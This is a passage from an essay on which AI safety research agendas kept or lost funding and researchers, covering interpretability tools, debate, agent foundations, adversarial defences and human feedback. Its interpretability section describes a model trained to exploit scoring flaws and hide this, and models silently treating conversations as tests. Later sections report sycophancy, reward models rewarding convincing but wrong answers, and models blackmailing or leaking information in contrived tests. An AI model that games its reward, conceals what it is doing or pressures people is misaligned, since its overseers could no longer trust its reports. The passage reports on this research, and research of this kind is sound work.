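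*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) makes the most direct challenge, arguing that linear probes also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. In the paper's toy example with three concepts, an SAE fails too, but a slower method recovers all three by working out the best features for each activation separately. This supports describing activations with a few features, but not using an SAE to find them. It is still unclear whether the slower method's advantage carries over to the tasks on which SAEs lost.

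The verdict has held for tasks where researchers know what they are looking for. It is less settled for discovering things they weren't looking for, which was always the more distinctive hope for SAEs. Nanda thought most of the interesting uses of SAEs involved this kind of discovery. Rakuten's project also shows that a method can perform worse on average and still suit a particular job.

### Reading activations in plain English

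In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that produces ordinary sentences instead of a list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement for general readers, explains that tools such as SAEs had taught the company a lot but that their output was still hard to interpret.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a natural language autoencoder (NLA) made from two copies of a language model. The first copy receives an activation h and writes an explanation of it. The second is trained to reconstruct h from the explanation alone. Training rewards both copies for making the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small, where ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Like an SAE, an NLA passes information through a bottleneck, which in this case is the written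 explanation.

This loss does not reward truth or readability either. In early experiments, the text sometimes became gibberish while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trains both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, after which the copies explain 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raises this to 60 to 80% and, in the team's tests, makes the explanations more informative.

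Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, so the team suspected faulty training data. The team then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This is good evidence for the method because the team could check the suspicion independently.

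The team also looked for signs that the model was treating a conversation as a test without saying so. It sampled 50 points in each response and flagged the response if any explanation mentioned a test. It flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its visible output. Nobody can check these explanations directly, but the share of flagged responses rose and fell as expected when the team made prompts more realistic or altered the relevant activations.

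Another experiment compared SAEs and NLAs directly. The team used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents then had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA could find it even without the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not what connected them.

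This win warrants caution. The NLA may have inherited knowledge of the secret because the team built it from the misaligned model itself, though they would do the same when auditing a real model. The team had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from a model's internals. Finally, a simple baseline was again hard to beat. When agents could search the part of the training data that contained the secret, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

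NLA explanations also often include false details. One described a text about Korean historical records as citing a particular Korean chronicle, which the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes over specifics, especially themes that recur at neighbouring words. NLAs are slow, too. Explaining each activation takes about 500 tokens (pieces of words), so reading every activation in a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

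An NLA is also a retreat from the original ambition. It can describe what an activation seems to contain but not how the model computed it, and the model that writes the description is also a black box. Anthropic still used feature-based methods to check some NLA findings, so SAEs are now one of several tools at Anthropic.

### Did researchers respond reasonably?

DeepMind's team and Kantamneni's both made predictions that could fail. They expected SAEs to help in difficult conditions, and they reported that they had been wrong. But neither team named in advance a score that would count as failure, and before 2025 most of the field had judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed a model's activations, which is weak evidence of usefulness.

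Researchers changed direction quickly, at least at the two companies. DeepMind's team changed its plans as soon as it had the results. Subhash Kantamneni led the 113-task study and was then one of three joint lead authors on the NLA paper. Such a move is easier than switching from xenon detectors to axion searches, since much of the same knowledge and equipment remains useful. Neither company appears to publish what it spends on each method, so it is harder to judge how money moved.

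Rival methods had support before SAEs disappointed. Linear probes are an old method that takes little compute, and several groups were already training models to describe activations in words. Researchers who left SAEs could therefore move to other methods, though most of the alternatives are also ways of studying a model's internals. Marks's doubt about interpretability as a whole has had much less effect on these teams' work.

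The harshest criticism of SAEs came from people who had invested in them. DeepMind's team had built Gemma Scope, and its verdict is more credible than the same verdict from a competitor because it made the team's own past work look less valuable. Groups at Bristol and elsewhere outside the big companies also criticised SAEs. The evidence for NLAs, by contrast, comes almost entirely from Anthropic. The company has released its code and NLAs for several open models, so others can now test them against strong baselines as Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs.

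Nobody seems to have said beforehand what results would make them give up on sparse autoencoders. DeepMind's team has said what might make it return to them, and it now sets time limits for individual projects. A two-week limit can end a failing experiment, but an agenda can survive any number of failed experiments if each new one tries a slightly different version of the method.

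## Which other AI safety agendas were kept, changed or dropped?

Disappointing results rarely determined what happened to other AI safety agendas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, gave up agent foundations mainly because AI was advancing faster than the research. Researchers working on debate, a way of supervising AI systems, responded to early failures by changing their experiments. People kept proposing defences for image classifiers although most earlier ones had failed. Learning from human feedback worked so well commercially that most people no longer call it safety research.

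### Agent foundations at MIRI

Researchers in agent foundations hope their mathematics of goals and decisions will let them prove things about an AI before anyone builds it. MIRI made this its main work in 2013.

One of its problems was how an AI could trust an improved version of itself. An AI that acts only when it can prove an action is safe might want to build a successor that follows the same rule. It would then have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a set of axioms can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can already prove P. The AI therefore can't show in general that its own kind of proof is reliable. It could trust only a successor that reasons from weaker axioms, so each generation would have weaker axioms than the last.

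MIRI's best-known result, logical induction (2016), gives probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi. It treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true. The prices adjust so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. MIRI's researchers proved that a program can compute such prices, but their program is far too slow to use.

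In 2017 MIRI shifted most of its effort to a programme that aimed to build AI on foundations other than ordinary machine learning. It kept most of this work private. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He could not tell whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. Some staff left. This verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI kept supporting on a smaller scale.

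MIRI later turned away from agent foundations as part of a wider change of strategy. In a January 2024 update, it admitted that researchers everywhere, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. In an autumn 2023 poll, its researchers' median forecast put artificial general intelligence nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its new top priority was public communication and policy change, to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time.

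In June, MIRI (2024) announced that its agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had come to doubt that such work would produce significant results in time. The research could be on the right track and still take too long. A programme that needs thirty years is of little use if the systems it is meant for arrive in nine. WIMP researchers have no such deadline, because they can still search for dark matter in thirty years.

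A reader of the announcement objected that the point of halting AI development is to gain time for research like agent foundations. Someone at MIRI replied that it still paid for some alignment research but that its leaders did not have enough hope for agent foundations. One staff member had already dissented in the January update, arguing that research was what MIRI did best. The reader's objection is a good one because a halt would make slow mathematical work much more valuable. MIRI's choice makes sense if its staff can do more to bring about a halt than to prepare for one, and if other people continue the mathematical work.

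MIRI's donors kept funding it through the change. MIRI (2025) reported spending of $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024 and about $7.1 million in 2025. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, but most of that research is now about governance. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million of the $6 million it sought. It then received $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves. Because most of MIRI's research is no longer on agent foundations, its accounts make that agenda look healthier than it is.

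The researchers themselves had a harder time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski wrote that he had been unemployed for over a month, had no grant and had opened a page for small donations. Demski has continued the work, including research on how an AI could trust its successors. In its 2025 review, Arb Research also names Alex Altair, Sam Eisenstat and several others, and lists ten pieces of work. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a conference of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in its series.

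By Kitcher's reasoning, an unlikely but potentially valuable idea should keep a small group of researchers, which is roughly what happened here. But MIRI did not arrange this, and it depended on people being willing to work without secure funding. Opinions about the past work differ even within MIRI. One employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" but said that a separate research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

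### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue over a question in front of a weaker judge, who they hoped would not need to check the whole argument. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, with a million claims at the bottom. If a false claim at the bottom makes the original claim false, an opponent who knows where the mistake is can point to the faulty claim at each level. After six steps the judge has only one simple claim to check.

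The three researchers showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A judge who only checks a single adviser's proof can settle problems in NP, which is probably a much smaller class. They also tried debate on pictures of handwritten digits. An image classifier that saw six pixels was right 59% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them.

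Human judges were harder to help. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people questions about long stories and showed them arguments for different answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that neither one round of argument nor two significantly improved these people's accuracy. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano had also described a theoretical difficulty, "obfuscated arguments", in which the honest debater knows a conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step among a million.

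Researchers then tried longer debates with better debaters. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used skilled human debaters who could read and quote a story that the judge could not see. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half the sessions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters were language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

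These results are encouraging, but they do not simply overturn the 2022 ones, because the researchers had changed several things at once. An adviser who lies half the time is an easy baseline to beat. And when debaters can quote from a hidden text, some of the benefit comes from the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate beat the single adviser on every task tested. But when the judge could see as much as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A supervisor checking a stronger AI's mathematics is often in that position, able to see all the work but unable to tell whether it is right.

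Two studies from 2026 address these weaknesses, with different results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) hides no information from the judge, who sees the problem and a stronger model's answer and decides whether the answer deserves a reward in training. Hearing a critic helped the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken one. Human judges corrected themselves after a debate, but weaker AI judges did not. A single adviser gave no benefit, with accuracy going from 51.25% to 48.75%.

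The difference between human and AI judges matters because training a large model takes far more judgements than people could make. If only people benefit from debate, companies could use it to check a sample of answers but not to train on all of them. Debate may also get less reliable as the gap in ability grows. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four ways for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one, and all four did worse as the gap widened. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, debate succeeded 52% of the time and the other three less than 14%.

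Debate has kept its supporters and spread to new organisations. Irving took the idea from OpenAI to DeepMind and then to the British government's AI Security Institute, and Arb Research lists people at both DeepMind and the institute as still working on it. Arb's 2025 entries include a new form of debate, by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Irving, designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. One AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, so the honest side no longer has to find the exact mistake. The proof assumes that tiny changes in those estimates do not change the conclusion. This work on the problem Barnes and Christiano found is a better sign than the improved accuracy figures, because obfuscated arguments threaten debate however skilled the debaters are.

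### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Scalable oversight lost a major sponsor, but not because an experiment failed. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control superintelligent AI, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. That December the team reported an early test of weak-to-strong generalisation. It trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and on language tasks GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. The method worked less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, but overall the result gave the team a reason to continue.

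In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it was integrating the group's work into its other research. According to MIRI's newsletter, Leike complained that the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had since left OpenAI's work on long-term safety, including Collin Burns, who had led the weak-to-strong study.

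Leike joined Anthropic that same month to work on scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation, so the agenda lost its team but kept some of its leading researchers. The four-year target might have served as a stopping point, but OpenAI closed the team after ten months, long before anyone could say whether the target was realistic. The closure is therefore not evidence against scalable oversight, just as cancelling a detector does not produce a null result.

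### Defences for image classifiers

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a neural network can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice. This interested safety researchers because it looked like a small, measurable version of a larger problem. If nobody could make an image classifier reliable, it would be hard to trust a more powerful network with anything important.

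A classifier is robust on an image x if it gives the same answer for every altered image x + δ in which no colour value has changed by more than a set amount ε. In the most common test, ε is 8 steps on a scale of 255. Researchers proposed a great many defences, and most of them failed when other people tested them:

- In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner retested ten methods for detecting altered images, and none held up.
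- In 2018, with Anish Athalye, they examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Six failed completely and another failed partly.
- In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues retested 13 newer defences, whose inventors knew about the earlier failures. All 13 were weaker than their inventors had reported.

The inventors usually did not design their tests to find weaknesses in their own defences. Claiming that a defence works means claiming that no small change to an input will fool it, so each inventor was in effect reporting a null search for failures. Most of these searches were too weak to find failures that existed. Few inventors had any check on their tests comparable to LZ's detection of solar neutrinos.

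One approach has survived retesting. In adversarial training, researchers train the network on the worst altered version of each image they can find, which means choosing the network's weights θ to minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y)

where L is the network's error, y is the correct label and the maximum is over all changes δ within the limit. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues used this to get about 46% of altered images right on a standard set of small pictures. By 2024 the best figure was about 74%. Networks get nearly all of the unaltered pictures right, and people manage about 90% of the altered ones. That is real progress, at about four percentage points a year, on a problem that most people had expected to be a warm-up.

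Papers kept appearing throughout, and Carlini's public list of them has thousands of entries. This is probably partly because a new defence takes only a few months to develop, and a conference can accept it before anyone else has tested it. No one seems to have added up the money spent, and Silva's counts of safety papers exclude this work.

After chatbots became popular, much of the interest moved to protecting language models from users who try to talk them into breaking their rules. Again, the defences were weaker than reported. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 of them and defeated most more than 90% of the time, although most of the inventors had reported failure rates near zero. Arb Research estimates that more than 100 people now work full time on safeguards such as programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, mostly with money from the large AI companies.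 The years spent on image classifiers were useful because they produced people who know how to test a defence properly. But those years also give the clearest example among these agendas of researchers repeating a mistake after others had explained it to them.

### Learning from human feedback

It is hard to write down a rule for what makes an answer helpful, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Leike, used such choices to train AI systems. They first fitted a "reward model" that gives each behaviour a score r, so that

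probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. If A scores two points more, the chance is 88%. The researchers then trained the system to get high scores. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human choices, which took less than an hour to make.

Researchers who first trained AI systems on human feedback saw the method's main weakness at once, which is that a system can learn to look successful without succeeding. A simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Language models have the same problem. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human feedback made a model more convincing without making it more accurate. People became 24 percentage points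 more likely to approve its wrong answers to reading questions, and 18 points more likely to approve its faulty programs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had led the chatbot to flatter its users.

None of this slowed the method's spread, because it made language models much more pleasant to use. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and AI companies now routinely use human feedback or close variants of it. A keyword search for the method and its variants finds 25 preprints from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. The growth is very large, even though these counts exaggerate it because some of the search terms did not exist in 2021.

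Most of these papers have little to do with safety, so a paper count meant to show whether safety researchers cling to failed ideas should exclude this agenda. The method made products better, but it never solved the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't judge, which is why researchers study debate.

### What moved people and money

Results clearly moved resources at MIRI, which cut back its private 2017 programme and lost some staff because the work was not succeeding. DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders is another example. In debate research, the failures of 2022 changed the experiments more than they changed who worked on them.

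New kinds of models caused most of the other changes. GPT-4 led MIRI's leaders to think they had too little time for agent foundations. Because of chatbots, people moved from working on image classifiers to working on language models, and human feedback became an industry. The Superalignment team ended because of resignations. No outside funder appears to have forced any of these changes, although MIRI's leaders acted much like a funder when they stopped paying for agent foundations.

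The five tests give mixed results:

| Test | Agent foundations | Debate | Image classifiers | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions fixed beforehand? | No | Partly: it had to beat set baselines | Yes: a standard benchmark | Partly: people had to prefer the results |
| Resources moved after results? | Yes, but mostly because of AI's progress | Little: the experiments changed | Slowly, and mostly because of chatbots | Yes, towards it, after success |
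| Rivals supported? | Yes, mostly outside MIRI | Yes | Yes, within the same subject | Yes, including debate |
| Judges without a stake? | Few | Some | Yes: independent retesters | Some |
| Stopping point named? | No | No | No | No |

Research on image classifiers does best on the tests of prediction and independent judgement, yet its researchers kept publishing weak defences for years. The benchmark and the retesters showed which defences had failed, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether the next one was worth trying. Agent foundations does poorly on both tests, but MIRI still dropped it, because two people who had set up the team changed their minds and the institute paid the salaries. A small organisation can act on its leaders' doubts within months, which helps only if the leaders are right, and few people outside MIRI could check whether they were.

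## What decides which AI safety agendas get money and researchers?

AI companies mostly pay for safety work that also improves their products, and a few donors supply most of the grants. Outside the companies, researchers tend to work on topics that make good papers and that someone is available to teach. Researchers do switch to other work after disappointing results, but mostly because someone who already runs a team or controls a budget has changed their mind.

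### What the grants show

The most detailed public record of the field's money is a dataset posted online in July 2026. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, major papers and the founding and closing of organisations, and links each to a primary source. It measures attention by counting preprints whose titles or abstracts contain the usual phrases for each agenda.

The dataset includes 79 grants worth about $764 million. The largest share, $326 million, went to field-building, which means training programmes, new institutes and funds that pass money on. Evaluations received $96.7 million, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025, and interpretability received $1.04 million.

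Governments account for about 44% of the total, mostly since 2023. The largest donor's own figures contradict the compiler's conclusion that governments overtook philanthropists around 2023. That donor is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The 2025 figure alone is more than all the government money in the dataset across all years. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026.

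The compiler acknowledges weaknesses in the data. The event counts partly reflect how thoroughly each year was searched, with recent years searched most. The preprint counts depend on the search terms. The funding figures combine grants already paid with budgets that governments have only announced.

### Is interpretability short of money?

The dataset's compiler claims that interpretability has about 37 times as many papers as expected from its grants. The compiler calculated the expected number by multiplying interpretability's $1.04 million in grants by the number of papers the average agenda produces per dollar.

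But the dataset is missing many grants. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024) announced $1,095,017 for David Bau's research, which is more than the dataset's total. Open Philanthropy had earlier given Bau $562,128. It says it also gave $1 million to a Harvard group for research on interpretability and control. According to Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, it gave Stanford $743,500. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* reports another $737,000, partly for teaching, and *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $2.6 million for the research group EleutherAI.

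These six grants total $6.7 million. Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* describes another $9 million, from the NSF, for a computing platform for studying the insides of large models. With about $16 million in grants instead of $1 million, interpretability would have only two to three times the attention predicted from its funding. Goodfire has also raised $50 million from investors. The compiler reasonably kept this separate from grants because investors expect a return, but counting venture capital for every agenda would roughly eliminate the excess.

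This correction is unfair to interpretability, because the dataset is missing grants for other agendas too. It includes only $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for evaluations, while Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports spending roughly $25 million on better tests of what AI agents can do. But about $76 million of the $96.7 million for evaluations is budgets for government institutes and programmes in Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU. Canada's is spread over five years, and such institutes do more than evaluate models.

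Some interpretability funding is also recorded under general headings. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) lists $2.4 million under "capacity building" for MATS, a programme that trains researchers in interpretability and other subjects.

The biggest omission is what AI companies spend on their own research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay for large interpretability teams and their computers, and none of this spending appears as a grant. An agenda can therefore have many papers and few grants if companies pay for the research. Interpretability probably gets more attention than its grants alone would predict, though by much less than a factor of 37, but nobody has shown that this is still true once company spending is counted.

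### Did attention fall after the bad results?

The preprint counts are more useful for comparing years. The compiler also ran a single search for safety papers of all kinds, counting each paper once.

| Year | Interpretability preprints | Safety preprints | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 351 | 20% |
| 2022 | 81 | 427 | 19% |
| 2023 | 125 | 890 | 14% |
| 2024 | 257 | 2,191 | 12% |
| 2025 | 657 | 3,813 | 17% |

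The two searches use different terms, so the last column is not an exact share. In Silva's conference figures, which use a different definition, interpretability makes up over a third of safety papers. Even so, interpretability did not take over the field, since its output grew nearly tenfold in four years while the whole field's grew elevenfold.

Interpretability's share of the field's papers fell while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were most fashionable and rose in 2025, the year of the disappointing results. This is not clear evidence of favouritism, because many of the 2025 papers must have been under way before DeepMind published its results in March. The search terms also include probing, the simple method that beat SAEs, and a paper criticising SAEs counts as much as one promoting them.

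Arb Research's survey of 2025, which separates the methods better, lists 44 works under sparse coding, the heading that covers SAEs. That is more than under any other heading except miscellaneous attempts to make models misbehave. It lists only three under pragmatic interpretability, the approach DeepMind's team adopted instead. Researchers had not stopped writing about SAEs by the end of the year, even though some leading teams had moved away from them.

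### How many people work on each agenda?

Counts of people are even rougher. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical safety staff grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 600 in 2025, and non-technical staff from 100 to 500. Its figure for each organisation is "an intuitive guess" made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. One reader was surprised by how few safety researchers it counted at Anthropic and DeepMind.

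Arb's survey estimates how many people work on individual agendas. The survey's page *Pragmatic interpretability* (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025) puts that agenda at 30 to 60 people. The table compares some of these estimates with the number of works the survey lists.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff | Works listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models' behaviour by training on their outputs | over 500 | 18 |
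| Safeguards that screen inputs and outputs | over 100 | 6 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | 2–20 | 4 |

The 500 people in the first row would make up most of the 600 technical staff in the other estimate. The two sources evidently differ on whether training commercial models to behave well counts as safety research. Product work dominates the field if it does, while interpretability is one of the largest branches if it doesn't.

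The table also shows that the number of papers is a poor measure of people's time. The survey lists almost as many works on weak-to-strong generalisation as on safeguards, though at least five times as many people work on safeguards. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and one research group complained that the works listed under its name had made-up titles. These figures can distinguish a large agenda from a small one, but they can't show that people moved after a particular result.

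### Papers and products

Ease of publishing helps to explain why interpretability is popular at universities. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out that it suits academics because they can do useful work without the largest models and publish the results. An agenda about systems that do not exist yet has neither advantage. But agent foundations has stayed small despite needing hardly any computing power, so low computing needs are not enough to make an agenda popular. Researchers also need results that reviewers will recognise as progress, which SAE researchers had for years in their reconstruction scores.

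Companies have other reasons to favour an agenda. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers published by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were on improving human feedback, 24% on mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to reverse-engineer models), 13% on robustness and 11% on safety evaluations. None covered controlling AI systems that might be working against their developers, or the risks from many AI systems interacting.

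Research on human feedback fits a commercial explanation well, because it makes chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer such methods to speculative ones like debate, which would take years to become useful. Interpretability fits less well. It might eventually help companies design better models or satisfy regulators, but most customers would never notice it. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's values and history may explain this better than incentives common to all AI companies.

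They also found only one paper on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them, and did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to produce such work. Yet in March 2025 Anthropic published a study in which researchers had to uncover a goal hidden in a model. In June it reported that 16 models, placed in contrived situations, sometimes blackmailed people or leaked information. Companies assign most of their safety staff according to commercial usefulness, but they evidently start other work too.

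### Mentors and famous names

Training programmes can keep an agenda going because newcomers usually learn whatever their mentors work on. According to Coefficient Giving, which funds it, MATS now trains more than 100 aspiring researchers a year, equal to about a sixth of the estimated technical workforce. Employers reinforce the effect by strongly preferring technical researchers who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda.

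The same arrangement could also help a field change direction. If mentors drop a method, their next students will probably never take it up, whereas an established scientist would need a great deal of money to switch. MATS graduates have worked on evaluations and loss of control as well as interpretability, so the programme trains researchers for more than one agenda. We lack a record of which projects students chose before and after the SAE results.

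A commenter on the DeepMind team's December 2025 announcement blamed interpretability's popularity on the field's "genius worship culture", naming Chris Olah, whose 2020 work on circuits inside neural networks helped found mechanistic interpretability. The commenter wrote that the approach had been dominant for years and that its disappointing outcome was "entirely foreseeable".

Many readers disagreed. One replied that admiring heroes is common in society and can motivate people, though it is healthier to admire a character than a popular individual. Another argued that in many fields a few people achieve far more than the rest, so it is reasonable to pay them more attention. This reader accepted that the community overvalues theory and curiosity compared with simple baselines, but did not want it to stop appreciating exceptional people.

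The commenter deserves some credit for consistency, having left interpretability off a list of important safety problems in 2021. But they give no evidence that Olah's reputation, rather than the encouraging early results, drew people to interpretability. Separating the two effects would require comparing similar results from famous and unknown researchers, which nobody seems to have done.

Prestige is easier to see in grants. The technology publication Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (July 2026) that Resolution, a nonprofit founded the month before, had received Coefficient Giving's largest technical safety grant. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, leads the nonprofit. Resolution lists other founders from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Timaeus, a research group whose head of research gave up a tenured job. Coefficient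 Giving also approved an initial $10 million for an institute to attract top mathematicians, 12 days after first speaking with its leader, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman.

A new organisation has no results yet, so a funder has to judge its founders. A strong record is evidence of their ability, but weaker evidence that their agenda will work. Irving's record shows that he can build a research team, but not that debate will work. Tsimerman's grant, however, may reduce the field's dependence on its own celebrities, because it is meant to bring in mathematicians from outside.

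### A few large donors

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what each funder gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. The largest are:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
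| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are guesses. Longview's 2026 figure, for instance, is double what it moved in the first half of the year. On these estimates, Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of the listed money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026.

A donor that large can shape a field without meaning to. *Open Philanthropy Technical AI Safety RFP* invited proposals for about $40 million in early 2025 and named 21 research areas, which Open Philanthropy acknowledged were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". Its 2024 grants were more concentrated. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* reports that 68% of $28 million for technical safety went to evaluations and benchmarks, though it classified the grants mostly by name.

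Dependence on one donor is also risky. The FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, made $18.7 million in named AI safety grants in 2022 before the exchange collapsed that November. Some recipients had to give money back for reasons unrelated to their research.

Other funders now provide some protection. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced £27 million from a coalition of governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first round had more than 800 applicants. Staff shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board helped to choose 60, in subjects from economics to learning theory. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a research organisation with several backers, but Coefficient Giving is one of them. The OpenAI Foundation's money is independent of Coefficient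 Giving but comes from a large stake in an AI company, which raises a separate worry about independence from that company.

Donors' choices only partly explain which agendas grow. Research on human feedback grew without itemised grants, and interpretability papers multiplied with only modest grants. Donors have most influence over independent nonprofits, which have no product to sell and no university to pay their staff.

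### Does interpretability deserve its popularity?

All these forces could push people towards an agenda that is also good. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and they were most excited about mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance research. Interpretability's popularity at that time therefore matched informed opinion.

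But some of the same experts listed "not enough independent thought" among the field's mistakes. If they were copying one another, their 17 similar opinions are much weaker evidence than 17 independent ones would be. McLean also warns that the sample was not representative and included nobody from MIRI. The interviews took place before the main SAE failures, so they can't show whether experts changed their minds afterwards.

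In July 2025, Neel Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that his hope of fully understanding what AI systems think was probably dead. He had gone from seeing a "low chance of incredibly big deal" in mechanistic interpretability to seeing a "high chance of medium big deal". According to the interview's summary, he thinks the field is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though it still needs people.

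Those two opinions are compatible, because if the whole field is too small, interpretability can need more researchers while other agendas need them even more. Nanda also has less reason than most to say that other agendas need people more, since he helped to found interpretability research. His opinion doesn't settle how many people should work on interpretability, which depends on how much an extra person adds to each agenda, but it is better evidence of overcrowding than the dataset's ratio of papers to grants.

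A change in an agenda's real promise may take time to affect the other forces. Nanda's team changed direction at once, but students, reviewers and donors may not follow until the new approach has its own mentors, benchmarks and track record. In the meantime, the old agenda can keep growing on its earlier reputation.

### Six-week grants and ten-year detectors

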